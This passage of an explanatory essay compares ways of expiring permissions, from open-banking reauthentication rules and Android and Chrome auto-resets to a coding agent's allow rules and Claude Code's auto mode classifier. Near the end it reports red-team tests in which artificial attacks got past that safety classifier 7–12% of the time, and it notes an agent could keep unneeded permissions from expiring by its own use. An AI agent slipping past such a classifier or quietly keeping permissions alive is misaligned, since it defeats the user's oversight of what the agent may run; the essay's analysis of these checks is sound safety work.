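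The 90-day limit applied separately to each bank, and banks could ask customers to renew access more often. The European Banking Authority's *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) found that some banks asked every 90 days, some at shorter intervals and others every time the app accessed the account. A customer with four banks might have to renew the app's access four times, on four different dates.

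British and EU regulators both relaxed the requirement, but in different ways.

| | Old requirement | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| UK, from March 2022 | Prove identity to the bank every 90 days | Confirm to the app every 90 days that it may keep its access |
| EU, from July 2023 | Prove identity to the bank at least every 90 days | Prove identity to the bank at least every 180 days |

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the change to its 90-day reauthentication rules in *PS21/19* (2021), saying it would help remove barriers to growth and competition. Customers would reconfirm their consent with the app instead of authenticating with the bank, according to *FCA publishes changes to 90 day reauthentication rules* (2021) by OBIE, the body that ran open banking in the UK. Phillips-Jones, writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, says the change took effect on 26 March 2022,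 though the FCA gave apps until 30 September to start asking customers to reconfirm.

The EU's longer interval applied from 25 July 2023 (Financial Institutions News, *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023*, 2022). The European Banking Authority (EBA) had received 1,278 responses to its proposal. Some respondents wanted to keep the 90-day limit because they worried about fraud, while others wanted a year or more, or no renewal at all. The EBA also stopped banks from asking customers who use an app to renew more often, unless the banks have good reason to suspect fraud.

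The British version is closer to a review. Proving her identity shows only that the right person is using the account, while confirming her consent requires the customer to say whether she still wants the app to see it. However, the company asking her loses a customer if she says no, so it has little reason to encourage her to think it over.

### Why customers dropped out

Many customers seem to have lost access under the old 90-day re-authentication rule, but the figures come from people who wanted to end it. The regulator cited one trade association's estimate that apps lost around 20–40% of customers at the 90-day mark, according to Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement*. eMarketer's *UK regulator streamlines open banking by axing 90-day re-authentication mandate* puts the figure at over 50%, crediting the news site AltFi, and says these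 users chose to quit.

The two figures may not conflict, because an app that lost 20–40% of its customers at each renewal would lose 36–64% of them after two renewals. But neither report gives the method used to count the losses, and open-banking companies had an interest in a high number. *FCA 90-day rule change 'huge win' for Open Banking industry* (Duncan, 2021) quotes one of them, TrueLayer, welcoming the change. Banks had their own interest, since a tedious renewal could make a competitor's app less attractive.

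If the trade association was right and the drop-out rate stayed the same at every renewal, between 13% and 41% of customers would still be connected after a year of 90-day renewals, and between 36% and 64% after a year of 180-day renewals. In practice, the drop-out rate would probably fall over time, because the remaining customers would be keener.

Some of the people who dropped out surely no longer wanted the app, just as many people dropped unwanted subscriptions when they got a new payment card. Others may have wanted to keep it but missed the message, put off logging in or given up after the bank's website rejected their password. Britain's business department thought the rule appeared "to cause attrition even among engaged consumers", according to *FCA to overturn 90-day Open Banking quagmire*, a post by the consultancy Curinos.

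A regulator could separate these groups by checking how many people reconnected within a month and whether they had been using the app just before they lost access. Comparing drop-out rates before and after the British change would also help. If far fewer customers dropped out once they could renew within the app, the old losses must have come largely from the nuisance of renewing. All the drop-out figures above cover the old rule, so they can't show whether this happened.

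An unwanted expiry may do more damage when software is working unattended. The EBA notes that some accounting services need to collect data without the customer present, and couldn't when banks required a login each time. An agent working overnight would have the same problem if a permission it needed expired during the run.

### Android removes permissions from unused apps

Expiry based on disuse avoids most of this trouble because people don't have to renew anything they regularly use. Android 11 introduced an automatic reset that removes an app's permissions if nobody has used the app for a few months. The reset covers permissions that an app has to request with a prompt, such as camera access, so the app can ask for them again.

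Google later extended the reset to phones running Android 6 to 10. Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* that the rollout would begin in December 2021 and reach all such phones with Google Play services in early 2022.

The reset doesn't apply to permissions that an employer has fixed or to apps that administer a company's devices. An app can also ask its user to turn the reset off, which makes sense if the app works mainly in the background and the user rarely opens it.

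The biggest exception is for apps built for Android versions before 11, where the reset works only if the user turns it on. This could leave out many of the apps people are most likely to have forgotten, since apps abandoned by their developers years ago won't be updated for newer versions. Someone who remembered to turn on the reset for such an app could just as easily remove its permissions.

Visontay and Jiang don't say how many permissions the reset removes or how often people grant them again. The reset seems to explain few of the revocations in the two-week Android log described earlier, but the log could only include resets for apps that reached the required months of disuse during those two weeks.

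The share of removed permissions that people restore would be a useful measure of how often the reset wrongly removes permissions, but it would miss some mistakes. If the reset stops a phone-finding app from working in March, its owner may not find out until she loses her phone in August.

### Chrome removes permissions from unused websites

Google's Chrome browser does something similar with websites. According to Android Authority, Chrome began automatically removing unused permissions in 2023, including access to the camera and the user's location.

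Chrome later extended this to notifications, which websites can send even when they aren't open. Agarwal reports in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that people interact with fewer than 1% of these notifications. Chrome removes the permission only when a site sends a lot of notifications and the user rarely responds. It then tells the user, who can restore the permission or turn off automatic removal.

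This reverses the usual effect of doing nothing. If a user ignores Chrome's message, the permission stays revoked, and she needs to act only if she disagrees.

Google reported a "significant reduction in notification overload" in its tests, with very little change in the total number of clicks on notifications. Agarwal gives no figures for either, nor for how often people restored a permission. The small change in clicks was to be expected, because Chrome chose sites whose notifications people rarely clicked. Someone might also value a notification without clicking it, such as a storm warning that she reads on her lock screen.

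Later figures include the effects of measures other than expiry. Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026), in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications*, report that Google had cut notifications on Android by over 7 billion a day in 2026. Besides removing permissions from sites people no longer visit, Google had limited how many messages disruptive sites could send and taken permissions away from networks of abusive sites. Android Authority mentions a 30% fall in notifications on some Pixel phones, but that came from a button that let people unsubscribe with one tap.

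### Why disuse misses the most dangerous permissions

Disuse is a good sign that someone no longer needs a permission, but it doesn't show whether the permission is safe. The table shows how a 90-day disuse rule would affect four of a developer's permission rules.

| | She would want to keep it | She would want to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the past 90 days | `npm test` stays | A rule for any Python program stays |
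| Not used in the past 90 days | A script for the annual accounts goes | A rule for a finished project goes |

Expiring permissions that go unused gives the right result for the first and last of these. For the annual accounts script it is a nuisance, because she will have to approve the script again next year. Groll's thesis gives a similar example of an office worker who needs permission to submit a balance sheet once a year.

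The serious failure is the Python rule, which stays in force because the agent uses it so much. Google's approach to notifications allows for this problem. Besides removing unused permissions, Chrome revokes notification permissions for sites that Google finds have deceived people into granting them, however often people visit those sites.

Disuse is also harder to measure for agents. Android can check whether a person has opened an app, which is some evidence that she still wants it. An agent chooses many of its own commands, so it could keep a permission from expiring for months without the user knowing the permission exists. Perhaps an agent should keep a permission only if the user has also recently started a task that needed it, although someone would then have to work out which permissions each task needed.

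### Ninety-day expiry, in invented numbers

The developer from the opening section started the year with 12 saved rules, added 6 a month and revoked 1 a month. With no expiry, she ended December with 72. To see what expiry would change, we can leave out her June review and assume that she keeps using 4 of the original 12 rules and has finished with the other 8. We also assume that, of the 6 rules she adds each month, she revokes 1, keeps using 2, and has finished with 3 by the end of the month.

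Now suppose every rule expires three months after she saves it, counting from 1 January for the original 12. If she still uses a rule when it expires, the agent asks her about the next matching command, and she immediately saves the rule again.

| End of | In force without expiry | In force with expiry | Dormant rules removed in quarter | Extra prompts in quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 27 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
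| June | 42 | 25 | 9 | 10 |
| September | 57 | 31 | 9 | 16 |
| December | 72 | 37 | 9 | 22 |

Over the year, expiry removes 35 of her 44 dormant rules, at a cost of 52 extra prompts. In the stock equation, the 52 rules she saves again count both as new grants and as expiries:

12 + (72 + 52) − 12 − (35 + 52) = 37

The 37 rules left are the 28 she still uses and 9 dormant ones from the past three months.

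If rules expired only after three months of disuse, she would end the year with the same 37 and see no renewal prompts. She might still have to approve a few commands again, but if she needed one in five of the 35 expired rules once more before the end of the year, she would see 7 extra prompts instead of 52.

Fifty-two prompts a year is one a week, far fewer than a coding agent can produce in an afternoon. Each rule in regular use needs four renewals a year, though, so the number would grow as she added rules, reaching 112 at 28 rules. These counts also assume that she saves each rule again when it expires. If `npm test` expired and she answered "yes" each time without saving the rule, she would soon be back to forty prompts a week.

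Each of those 52 prompts gives her a chance to reconsider a rule. If she reads them all properly, she will have examined 22 of her 37 rules by December, leaving a granted-reviewed gap of 15. If she clicks through them without reading, the gap will be 37. Clicking through seems more likely, since a renewal prompt would look like any other approval prompt.

Expiry for disuse alone also leaves a gap of 37, about half the 72 she would have had without expiry, even though she hasn't reviewed anything.

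She could get most of the benefit of both methods by letting unused rules expire quietly and having to renew only the broadest ones. If three of her original rules were broad and she used them all year, she would have 12 renewals to consider, few enough for each to come with a clear account of what the agent had done under the rule. This combination is only a proposal, but it would direct people's attention to broad rules that are still in use, which would not expire through disuse.

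### Permissions that end with the task

A permission could also end when the agent finishes the job it was granted for, so the permission would never become dormant. The developer might allow Python while the agent repairs a date-formatting script, and the agent would have to ask again before using Python for something else.

The session-only approvals in Claude Code and VS Code are a rough version of this, but one session can include several unrelated tasks. In Claude Cowork, reopening an old session can also restore its permissions.

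More precise versions are mostly still research proposals. For example, software could predict from a user's request that the agent needs a particular folder, and grant access to it only for that request. The prediction would have to be accurate, because the agent can't do the work if it has too little access, and too much can let it do damage before the task ends.

If the user granted permissions for each task, nobody would have to predict them, but she would see many more prompts. If she gave the agent ten tasks a week that needed Python, she would approve Python about 500 times a year, compared with four times under 90-day expiry. By the second month she would probably have stopped reading the requests.

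### Setting broad rules aside

Among these products, Claude Code's auto mode comes closest to expiring dangerous rules that are still in use, because it sets aside the broadest allow rules regardless of their age or how often the agent uses them. The classifier would check each of the developer's Python commands instead.

This deals with the rules that expiry for disuse misses, without the user having to do anything. It isn't a review, because nobody asks her whether she still wants the rule. It also depends on the classifier recognizing dangerous commands. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research test the classifier with artificial attacks designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of those attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

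Anthropic has tested auto mode as a whole, but it hasn't published a comparison of the mode with and without the broad rules, which would show how much of the benefit comes from setting those rules aside. Someone who had no broad rules would gain nothing from setting them aside.

The rules also return as soon as the user leaves auto mode, which she may do because the classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code to an outside service. Anthropic says that a user who wants the agent to do one of these things must switch to another mode or run the command herself. If she switches to manual approval to let the agent send one file, her old Python rule applies again until she switches back.

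Claude Code can also return to manual approval automatically, after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear whether the broad rules come back when this happens. If they do, they would return just after the classifier had repeatedly blocked the agent's actions as unsafe. Anthropic could prevent this by keeping the broad rules suspended in every mode until the user reviewed them and confirmed she still wanted them.
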